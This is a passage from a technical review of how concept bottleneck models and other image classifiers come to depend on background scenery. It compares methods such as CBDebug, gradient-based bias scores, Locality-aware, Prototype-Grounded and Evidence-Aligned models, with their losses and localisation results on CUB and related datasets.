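CBDebug needs a person or a language model to recognise the unwanted concepts. A language model did this about as well as the six people, and CBDebug then reached 58.3% with Post-hoc CBM. But if none of the concepts describes the scenery, there is nothing to mark and no score from which to compute the weights. CBDebug also treats a concept as unwanted for every class, so it can't remove "water" as evidence for one species and keep it for another. The results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 16 points for the 51.9%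 figure with Post-hoc CBM.

### Finding scenery in a network without named concepts

An ordinary classifier has no list of concepts for a person to check. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for scenery in such a network by examining its mistakes. They take patches from the images that the network assigns to a class and break down their features into ten concept vectors with no negative entries. For each misclassified image, they then move the features $a$ a step in the direction that lowers the class loss $L$:

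$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

Here $d$ is the size of the step. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the features of that one image change.

When the network mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the picture already contains the bird but not water, so the step tends to switch on a "sea" concept. When the network mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, the step tends to switch that concept off. Concepts for the bird itself change less consistently. A concept's bias score for a class is the average of two net rates. The first is how often the step switches the concept on for members of the class that the network missed, minus how often it switches it off. The second is how often the step switches the concept off for images wrongly assigned to the class, minus how often it switches it on. If these net rates were 0.7 and 0.6 for "sea", its bias score would be 0.65.

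On Waterbirds, patches for concepts that scored above 0.55 consisted mostly of background. Vitry and colleagues subtracted these concepts from each test image's features and rescaled the result to the features' original length. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, while deleting the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%.

Removal helped a great deal here without retraining, unlike in the concept bottleneck models with few concepts. This may be because the network can still use many other features and the rescaling makes up for some of the lost evidence.

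The method needs no background labels, but it needs a separate set of class-labelled images on which the network makes enough mistakes to learn from. If the network is nearly always right on those images, it must first be tested on harder ones. The method also works poorly for clues that are spread across the picture, because it builds its concepts from small patches. Vitry and colleagues warn that if one concept vector contains both sea and seabird, suppressing it also removes useful information about the bird.

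### Scenery that enters over successive training

Removing scenery once may not be enough if the model keeps learning, because semantic drift can also grow over successive rounds of training. In one example from Elisha and colleagues, a network learns new classes in batches, and its explanation map for an electric guitar eventually highlights the surroundings instead of the instrument.

For the general claim that such drift is common, they rely on earlier research. Their own measurements across batches follow the method they propose, which trains the model to base its decisions on outlined parts such as the beak. They use explanation maps that divide up a class's logit among the pixels. If $\rho$ is the share that falls on the outlined parts, the background receives about

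$$f_y(x)\,(1-\rho)$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the logit of the correct class. Raising $\rho$ therefore lowers the background's share without a separate penalty. On CUB, the share on the outlined parts of the first 20 species rose from 52% after the first batch to 72% after the tenth, while the background's share fell from 46% to 28%. For a logit of 10, the background's contribution would fall from 4.6 to 2.8.

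This shows that the method can reverse the drift, at least as measured by the maps. But training directly rewards higher values on the outlined parts in the same kind of map, so some of the improvement is expected. Accuracy on unfamiliar scenes is a more independent test. Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 network on 2,500 images and tested it on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 21.9% to 36.9%. With an older method that preserves the model's own earlier maps, it was 21.6%. These results support training on outlined parts, but they are little evidence about drift over many rounds because the experiment used only one round of fine-tuning.

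Elisha and colleagues chose not to erase the background completely because the automatically generated list of parts may leave out useful features, and scenery can help a network estimate an object's size or position. A second penalty keeps the pattern of the background in each map roughly constant but lets the background's total contribution shrink. Without this penalty, accuracy on CUB fell from 83.7% to 78.4%. However, if the saved map already highlights foliage, the foliage may stay prominent within whatever background contribution remains.

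The method needs stored old images and reliable outlines of the parts, and it can steer the model wrongly if the outlines are wrong. Elisha and colleagues tested it on ordinary classifiers and left concept bottleneck models to future work. A bottleneck model could also mislead its users, because the name "curved beak" would stay the same even if the score behind it drifted towards foliage during later training.

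## Tying concepts to image regions and example parts

Deleting scenery concepts or randomising backgrounds can make a classifier depend less on scenery, but neither makes a "curved beak" score depend on the beak. Several groups have tried to train models to have that dependence, using different amounts of labelling. The Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model needs only class labels, because CLIP and a language model supply the rest. Prototype-Grounded Concept Models need concept labels and a way to cut an image into parts. The Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model needs concept labels and, for at least some images, outlines of the regions that show each concept.

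### One prototype per concept, guided by CLIP

A label-free model copies CLIP's score for a whole image, which doesn't show where the concept appears. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead applies CLIP to small patches of the image. GPT-4o first lists concepts that many species share, each pairing an attribute with a part, such as "black beak" or "solid yellow wing".

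The basic classifier is simple. ResNet-50 turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, the model averages the 49 vectors, one layer of weights turns the average into concept scores, and a second layer turns the scores into a class. So far, nothing connects the "black beak" unit with beaks. The method makes that connection through these steps, with the settings for CUB:

1. It crops the photograph into 49 overlapping patches, one for each grid position, and CLIP compares every patch with every concept phrase.
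2. Each concept has a prototype, a learned vector as long as the grid vectors. The model computes the cosine similarity between every prototype and every grid vector.
3. At each position, the model keeps only the seven concepts that CLIP ranks highest for that patch. It converts their prototype similarities into weights with a softmax and adds up the weighted prototypes.
4. It averages these sums over all positions and predicts the class from the average. The error of this extra prediction, the auxiliary loss, trains the prototypes.

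The prototype similarities then serve as a target for the concept scores. Let $F(p)$ be the grid vector at position $p$ and $w_k$ the weights for concept $k$. Because the score is computed from an average, each position makes a separate contribution to it:

$$V_k(p) = \frac{w_k \cdot F(p)}{49}$$

Let $M_k(p)$ be the similarity between prototype $k$ and position $p$ if that prototype is among the three most similar there, and a large negative number otherwise. The location loss compares the two maps after a softmax over the positions:

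$$L_{\text{local}} = \sum_k \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(V_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(M_k)\big)$$

Training minimises the class loss plus 0.5 times the location loss and 0.1 times the auxiliary loss.

Because of the softmax, adding the same amount to $V_k$ at every position changes the concept score but not the location loss. The loss therefore teaches the model where the evidence for "black beak" lies, but not whether the bird has a black beak. No other term uses a concept label, so the model has to learn how high each score should be from the class labels.

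Jeon and colleagues tested the prototypes on a toy problem in which each image contains four handwritten digits and its class is those digits in sorted order. Each digit came with three candidate concepts, the correct one and two chosen at random, and most prototypes learned to match the right digit. This works because the correct candidate is always present while the wrong ones vary, but CLIP's mistakes are probably less random. If it regularly ranks "black beak" highly for patches of a black head, the "black beak" prototype may learn to match the head.

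Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits CLIP's biases and that CLIP isn't designed to find fine details. When they reduced the patch size from 56 pixels to 32, the heat maps' coverage of the relevant part's box fell from 51% to 44%, probably because CLIP could no longer identify which part a patch showed.

### What remains after deleting the part

The table shows the results on CUB. For each prediction, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the photograph showed the concepts that contributed most to it. They compared the heat maps with part locations and boxes they had marked on 300 photographs.

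| | Label-free | VLG-CBM | Locality-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 73.2% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| Top concepts present in the photograph | 44.7% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Heat maps that include the part's location | 65.3% | 53.8% | 72.4% |
| Overlap between heat map and box (IoU) | 28.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Share of the box that the heat map covers | 37.6% | 30.6% | 51.2% |
| Share of the score left after deleting the part | 87.2% | 90.4% | 79.3% |

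GPT-4o judged the concepts behind the Locality-aware model's predictions to be present more often, although it was prompted to be lenient. With CUB's human labels instead, the figures were lower (23.7%, 55.2% and 62.8%) but in the same order.

The heat maps improved less than the coverage figure suggests. They covered much more of each part's box than the label-free model's maps did, but the overlap hardly rose, so the highlighted areas must have grown too. The improvement was clearer on photographs of cars, where 71.6% of the maps included the right part, compared with 38.3% for the label-free model and 20.9% for VLG-CBM.

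Heat maps also favour this model because Jeon and colleagues made them with Grad-CAM, which for this design gives $V_k$ with the negative values removed, and the location loss trains $V_k$ directly. Deletion is a more independent test, in which the researchers set every pixel in the part's box to zero and compared the concept score before and after. The label-free model's scores kept 87% of their value and VLG-CBM's kept 90%, so most of each score didn't depend on the named part.

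The Locality-aware model's scores still kept 79% of their value. On animal photographs from ImageNet they kept 88%, and on skin images 66%, in both cases less than the other two models' scores. This is an improvement, but a user who sees a high score for "black beak" still can't assume that the beak produced most of it. The test also has no control. Some of the fall may come from the black rectangle itself, and deleting an unrelated area of the same size would have shown how much.

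### A table of example parts

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* defines each concept by pictures that a person can look at. The method centers on a table in which each row pairs a picture of an image part, called a prototype, with the concepts the model attaches to it. For example, a row might pair a lock of hair with "blond hair" and "wavy hair".

To process a new photograph, a segmentation program first cuts it into parts and hides everything outside each part. For faces, the parts are skin, hair, lips and nose. An encoder network turns each part into a vector, compares it with the vectors for the pictures in the table, and converts the similarities into a probability $q_j$ of selecting row $j$. If $\pi_j$ is the probability that row $j$ gives to a concept, the prediction for the part is

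$$P(\text{concept}) = \sum_j q_j\, \pi_j$$

The model rounds the results to zeros and ones before predicting the class. In this invented example, the part is a pair of lips and the table has three relevant rows.

| Picture in the row | Probability of selection | Smiling | Mouth open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, open smile | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Closed lips | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Open mouth without a smile | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
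| Prediction for the part | | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Training rewards correct concepts, the correct class, and prototypes that look like the parts they are selected for. Two further steps prevent a row from holding information that its picture doesn't show. The model computes each row's vector from the picture itself, and halfway through training it replaces every learned picture with the most similar part from a real training image.

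A concept then has an explicit definition. If only two rows are labeled "red", a part counts as red when it looks enough like one of those two pictures. A person can check whether every picture labeled "red" in the table is red.

### What the hidden pixels guarantee

Hiding the rest of the photograph guarantees that a "smiling" prediction made from the lips doesn't depend on hair colour, because the encoder never receives the hair pixels. The heat maps and training penalties discussed so far don't guarantee this.

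The guarantee covers only which part is used, so it doesn't show which property of the lips produced the match. The outline may also carry information from outside the part, since the segmentation program has access to the whole photograph. In addition, "looks like" here means that a neural network encoder gives two parts similar vectors, and a person comparing the pictures by eye may disagree about which parts are similar. Norrenbrock and colleagues made the same complaint about ProtoPNet.

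The CUB experiments lack even this protection. The researchers treated the whole photograph as one part, so a prototype could combine the bird with its branch. They also trained on vectors from a network that had already learned the species and concepts, instead of on the photographs. The CUB results are therefore evidence about accuracy and interventions, but not about whether a concept depends on the right part of a bird.

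The model was about as accurate as an ordinary concept bottleneck model. It classified 63.4% of the CUB photographs correctly, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary model. On faces, where the task was to predict three attributes such as "young", its class accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.0%, and its balanced concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3%. More rows make the model more accurate but give the user more to check. The researchers used 30 rows for coloured digits, 120 for faces and 350 for CUB.

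### Correcting the table

A user who finds a wrong row can delete it or change its concepts without retraining the model. To test this, the researchers mislabelled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s in the training data, so some rows showed a 3 but carried the concept "1". Deleting the wrong rows raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

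These corrections fix the model for all future images, whereas an ordinary intervention fixes one prediction. The test was easy, though, because people can easily tell a 3 from a 1. A row labeled "pointy nose" that shows a narrow nose is harder to judge, and a table for faces has 120 rows to check.

Users can also correct a single image through the table. In the example above, suppose the person isn't smiling. The user's correction rules out the first row, and the other two rows share its probability in proportion. The value for "smiling" falls from 0.71 to 0.13, and the value for "mouth open" also falls, from 0.73 to 0.33. This second change helps if the person's lips are closed, but it introduces a new error if the person is talking.

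In experiments on CUB, where concepts depend strongly on one another, correcting through the table improved concept and class accuracy much more than correcting concepts separately. Separate corrections worked better on faces, where the concepts are less closely related.

### Evidence maps trained with outlines

Neither method directly trains a concept score to depend on a region that a person has marked. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, introduced the Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model for this purpose. It starts from CLIP's vision transformer, which gives a vector $F(p)$ at each position of a 16 by 16 grid. Each concept $c$ has a filter $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$. The filter produces a map of evidence, and the average of the map is the concept score:

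$$e_c(p) = w_c \cdot F(p) + b_c, \qquad z_c = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{p \in \Omega} e_c(p)$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of grid positions. A linear class predictor receives only the scores $z_c$. The Locality-aware model also averages over a grid, so it differs mainly in its training signal.

Three losses use the outlines. The matching loss takes the average vector $r_c$ inside the outlined region and asks which concept's filter it resembles most:

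$$L_{\text{match}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(r_c, w_c)/0.12)}{\sum_d \exp(\cos(r_c, w_d)/0.12)}$$

Suppose the vector for an outlined beak has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the "curved beak" filter and 0.3 with the filters for "red wing" and "streaked breast". The fraction is then 0.73 and the loss is 0.32. Training lowers the loss by moving the beak's vector and the "curved beak" filter closer together.

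A filter that matches the beak could still respond to other places, so the grounding loss rewards positive evidence inside the region and negative evidence outside it:

$$L_{\text{ground}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{\text{inside}}\, s(-e/\tau) + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{outside}}\, s(e/\tau)\Big]$$

The function $s(u) = \ln(1+\exp(u))$ is close to zero when $u$ is strongly negative, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. The quantity $e$ leaves out the constant $b_c$. Averaging the two areas separately makes a small beak count as much as the rest of the picture.

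The perturbation loss tests what the score depends on. During training, the method replaces the outlined region with a blurred, noisy fill and records the change in the score, $\Delta_{\text{target}}$. It does the same to other areas of similar size on the same object, which gives $\Delta_{\text{control}}$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{pert}} = s\big(\delta - \Delta_{\text{control}} + \Delta_{\text{target}}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s\big(\delta + \Delta_{\text{target}}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, h\big(\Delta_{\text{control}}\big)$$

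where $\delta$ is 0.25 and $h$ penalises changes in either direction. The first term asks for a larger fall when the beak disappears than when something else does, the second asks for a fall when the beak disappears, and the third asks for little change otherwise.

### A map with four cells

A 2 by 2 map with invented numbers shows what the losses add for the concept "curved beak". Its cells cover the beak, the wing, the breast and a branch. The example uses $\tau = 1$ and no constant. Removing a region sets its cell to zero and leaves the others unchanged, and the wing is the only control.

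| | Evidence mostly on the beak | Evidence mostly on the wing |
|---|---|---|
| Beak cell | 4 | −1 |
| Wing cell | 1 | 4 |
| Breast cell | −1 | 1 |
| Branch cell | 0 | 0 |
| Concept score (average) | 1 | 1 |
| Grounding loss | 0.40 | 1.66 |
| Change in score without the beak | −1 | 0.25 |
| Change in score without the wing | −0.25 | −1 |
| Perturbation loss | 0.68 | 2.44 |

Both maps give the same score, so an ordinary concept label can't distinguish them, but both region losses are lower for the map with its evidence on the beak.

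The example leaves out the mixing of information between positions in a transformer. Because of this mixing, a trained model could put all its evidence in the beak cell and satisfy the grounding loss while still getting that evidence from the plumage, which only the perturbation loss would detect.

### Comparison with twelve other models

Yan and colleagues compared their model with twelve others on the same CLIP network. They measured localisation with a version of the Concept Trustworthiness Score, again using a 90-pixel box around each heat map's peak. Six datasets had suitable annotations, including PACO-LVIS and Pascal-Part, which show everyday objects and animals, and MonuMAI, which shows the façades of historic buildings.

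The table includes eight of the twelve. One of them, ProtoCBM, comes from Huang and colleagues, who also created the score. ProtoCBM compares prototypes with separate grid positions instead of averaging the grid first, and it trains without location labels. All figures are percentages.

| Model | PACO-LVIS | Pascal-Part | MonuMAI | FunnyBirds | CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 55.5 | 57.6 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 34.3 | 91.3 |
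| VLG-CBM | 30.3 | 56.5 | 44.7 | 61.8 | 22.4 | 17.5 |
| Sequential concept bottleneck | 52.0 | 55.7 | 64.5 | 88.2 | 56.2 | 85.9 |
| Joint concept bottleneck | 45.1 | 59.5 | 49.5 | 69.7 | 53.1 | 86.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 52.7 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 77.5 | 47.2 | 86.8 |
| Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model | 46.8 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 75.4 | 36.0 | 85.8 |
| ProtoCBM | 32.7 | 36.0 | 61.8 | 55.6 | 27.6 | 62.9 |
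| Prototype-Grounded | 46.2 | 50.9 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 51.7 | 73.0 |
| Evidence-Aligned | 83.2 | 89.7 | 91.0 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 99.9 |

The Evidence-Aligned model scores highest on every dataset, beating the best of the other twelve by 8.6 to 42.2 points. The minimal model localises concepts on CUB less well than either ordinary model, despite its penalty on leakage.

ProtoCBM's low scores are harder to explain, since Huang and colleagues reported a large improvement in localisation with their own networks. Yan and colleagues had to adapt ProtoCBM to CLIP, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The result still suggests that a spatial design alone won't reliably tie a concept to the right part of an image.

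The model was also accurate with this network, classifying 86.0% of the CUB photographs correctly, slightly more than a linear classifier on CLIP's features (84.4%). The ordinary joint model reached only 57.1% and the minimal model 61.4%, well below the roughly 77% that Almudévar and colleagues reported for both designs. Yan and colleagues used all 312 attributes with per-image labels and only 3,994 training photographs, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

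With a smaller convolutional version of CLIP, the Evidence-Aligned model's accuracy on CUB fell to 54.3%, compared with 67.1% for the linear classifier. Its localisation was still the best of the group, at 76.2%, so better localisation can come with lower accuracy.

### A map on the beak can still depend on the wing

Yan and colleagues also trained the model with different combinations of the region losses and measured how it responded when they filled a region with the picture's average colour. For comparison, they did the same to areas of about the same size elsewhere on the object. The "larger fall" column shows how often removing the correct region lowered the score by more than the average fall from removing the other areas. Concept precision is the mean average precision over all concepts, which is higher when the model ranks images that show a concept above those that don't. These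 are the results on CUB.

| Region losses used | Localisation | Larger fall for the right region | Concept precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% | 32.8% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| Perturbation only | 23.5% | 95.2% | 32.9% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% | 32.0% |

Without region losses, localisation was about as good as placing a box at random. With all three losses, it was nearly perfect. Concept precision barely changed and class accuracy stayed at about 86%, so no one could have distinguished the two models by those measures alone.

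The middle rows matter most for interpreting heat maps. Matching and grounding moved nearly all the maps to the right part, but the scores became no more sensitive to removing that part. The perturbation loss made the scores far more sensitive, but the maps stayed mostly in the wrong place. This is the clearest experimental evidence that a heat map can be in the right place without the score depending on that place, and vice versa.

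Removing the right region lowered the full model's scores by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, so the fall was modest on at least one of the six datasets. Removing other regions lowered the scores by at most 0.21 standard deviations.

Prototype-Grounded Concept Models did well on one version of this test. Yan and colleagues measured how much more a score fell after removing the right region than after removing another area, then divided that difference by the typical change after removing another area. This ratio was higher for the Prototype-Grounded model than for the Evidence-Aligned one on PACO-LVIS, Pascal-Part and MonuMAI, reaching 15.2 against 7.7 on MonuMAI. A higher ratio is expected because the Prototype-Grounded model hides everything outside the part, so changes elsewhere should have little effect. But its scores fell more for the right region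 than for another area less often than the Evidence-Aligned model's did (in 65% of cases against 78% on PACO-LVIS, and 73% against 94% on Pascal-Part).

### Labelling only a few images

Outlines take a lot of work to draw, so Yan and colleagues trained the model with concept labels and outlines on only 5% of the images and class labels on the rest. On CUB, where the 5% came to 200 photographs, the model's localisation was 85.5%, compared with 13.4% for a model without region losses and 56.2% for the best of the twelve other models trained with its usual labels. The model also beat all twelve on the other five datasets, by at least 3.4 points.

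Concept precision fared worse, falling from 32.0% to 23.0% on CUB and from 81.5% to 47.2% on MonuMAI, where 5% was only 53 images. A model can learn where to find a beak from a few outlines, but it needs many more labels to learn what kind of beak it is. With all the concept labels kept and only the outlines reduced to 5%, precision on CUB stayed at 31.9% and localisation was 81.7%.

Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, found a similar pattern with a stricter design. The model computes one vector for each of 12 body parts, and a fixed table restricts each concept to the vector for its own part, so "wing colour" can never use the "beak" vector. But naming a vector "beak" doesn't ensure that the model looks at the beak. Without marked part locations, the attention for a part peaked in the right place only 8.0% of the time. Marking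 locations on about 27 photographs raised this to 52.8%, and marking them on all 5,394 raised it to 70.4%. Class accuracy rose only from 86.4% to 88.9%.

Ramachandram counted a peak as correct only if it lay within one patch of the marked location on a 32-by-32 grid. That is a much smaller target than a 90-pixel box, so the 70.4% can't be compared with the 98.4% in the table above.

### How much the localisation score proves

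Yan and colleagues' score counts near misses as correct. On most of their datasets, the box only has to touch the outlined region, so the peak of the heat map can lie well outside it. Huang and colleagues' original rule requires the whole region to lie inside the box. On faces, almost any box near the centre touches several features, which may explain why even the label-free model scored 91.3%. The Evidence-Aligned model still leads on small regions, where chance hits are rarer. For regions covering less than 1% of the image, it succeeded 83.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three of the other models.

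Alshami and colleagues use a stricter measure, the share of a heat map's positive values that falls inside the concept's region:

$$\frac{\sum_{p \in \text{region}} \max(A(p), 0)}{\sum_p \max(A(p), 0)}$$

Here $A(p)$ is the map's value at position $p$. They did not test the Evidence-Aligned model. For the six models they tested with Grad-CAM on Pascal-Part, only 6% to 7% of the positive values fell inside the right region, although concept accuracy was about 96% for most of these models. Models of the same kinds scored between 56% and 60% on Yan and colleagues' looser measure, which was applied to a different selection of images from that dataset.

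The choice of heat map method also affects how the models rank. On CUB, the minimal model came last of the six with Grad-CAM (26%) but tied for first with a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient (29%). A ranking based on one kind of heat map may therefore depend on the heat map method as much as on the models.

Another problem is that the Evidence-Aligned model trains on the kind of annotation used to test it. On CUB, its training regions are squares centred on the marked part locations, and the test checks whether the box contains such a location. Eleven of the twelve other models had no such regions to train on. The grounding loss also trains the evidence map directly, and for this design Grad-CAM reproduces the positive part of that map, apart from the constant and the scale. A high score is therefore good evidence that the training carries over to new photographs, but weak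 evidence that the design is better than the others.

The removal test is somewhat more independent, because it fills the regions differently than training does. But it still checks a response that the perturbation loss directly rewards, and on CUB it uses the same kind of squares as training. A test on birds with unfamiliar combinations of parts would show more about whether the scores depend on the named properties.

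### Concepts that no outline can settle

Some concepts don't have a specific region. On CUB, 34 of the 312 attributes describe the whole bird, such as its size, shape or main colour, and Yan and colleagues trained these without region losses. They did the same for "bald", "blurry" and "young" on faces. Their flower and food datasets each had more than 1,000 concepts and no outlines, so they trained the model on those datasets with only concept and class losses. Ramachandram gives size and shape a separate vector that can draw on the whole bird. That makes sense, but it leaves no check on which evidence the model uses for these concepts.

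Even when a concept has a region, other concepts may share it, as "curved beak" and "black beak" do. Neither the localisation test nor the removal test can distinguish such concepts, so only the concept labels can separate them. On CUB, the Evidence-Aligned model's concept precision was just 32%.

In Ramachandram's example of a Tennessee warbler photograph, the model's attention was on the right parts of the bird, but three of the concepts shown were wrong despite high confidence. A user can at least see that the model erred in identifying the concepts, not in locating the relevant parts.

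A concept tied to the right part of the image can also leak information about the class. Ramachandram compared joint training with a version in which the class loss never updated the concepts. With all 312 attributes, accuracy was 89.0% with joint training and 77.1% without it. When Ramachandram corrupted half the concepts at random, the jointly trained model's accuracy hardly changed, while the other model's collapsed. The jointly trained model's uncorrupted scores must have held enough information about the species to make up for the corrupted half, even though each part concept used only the vector for its own part.
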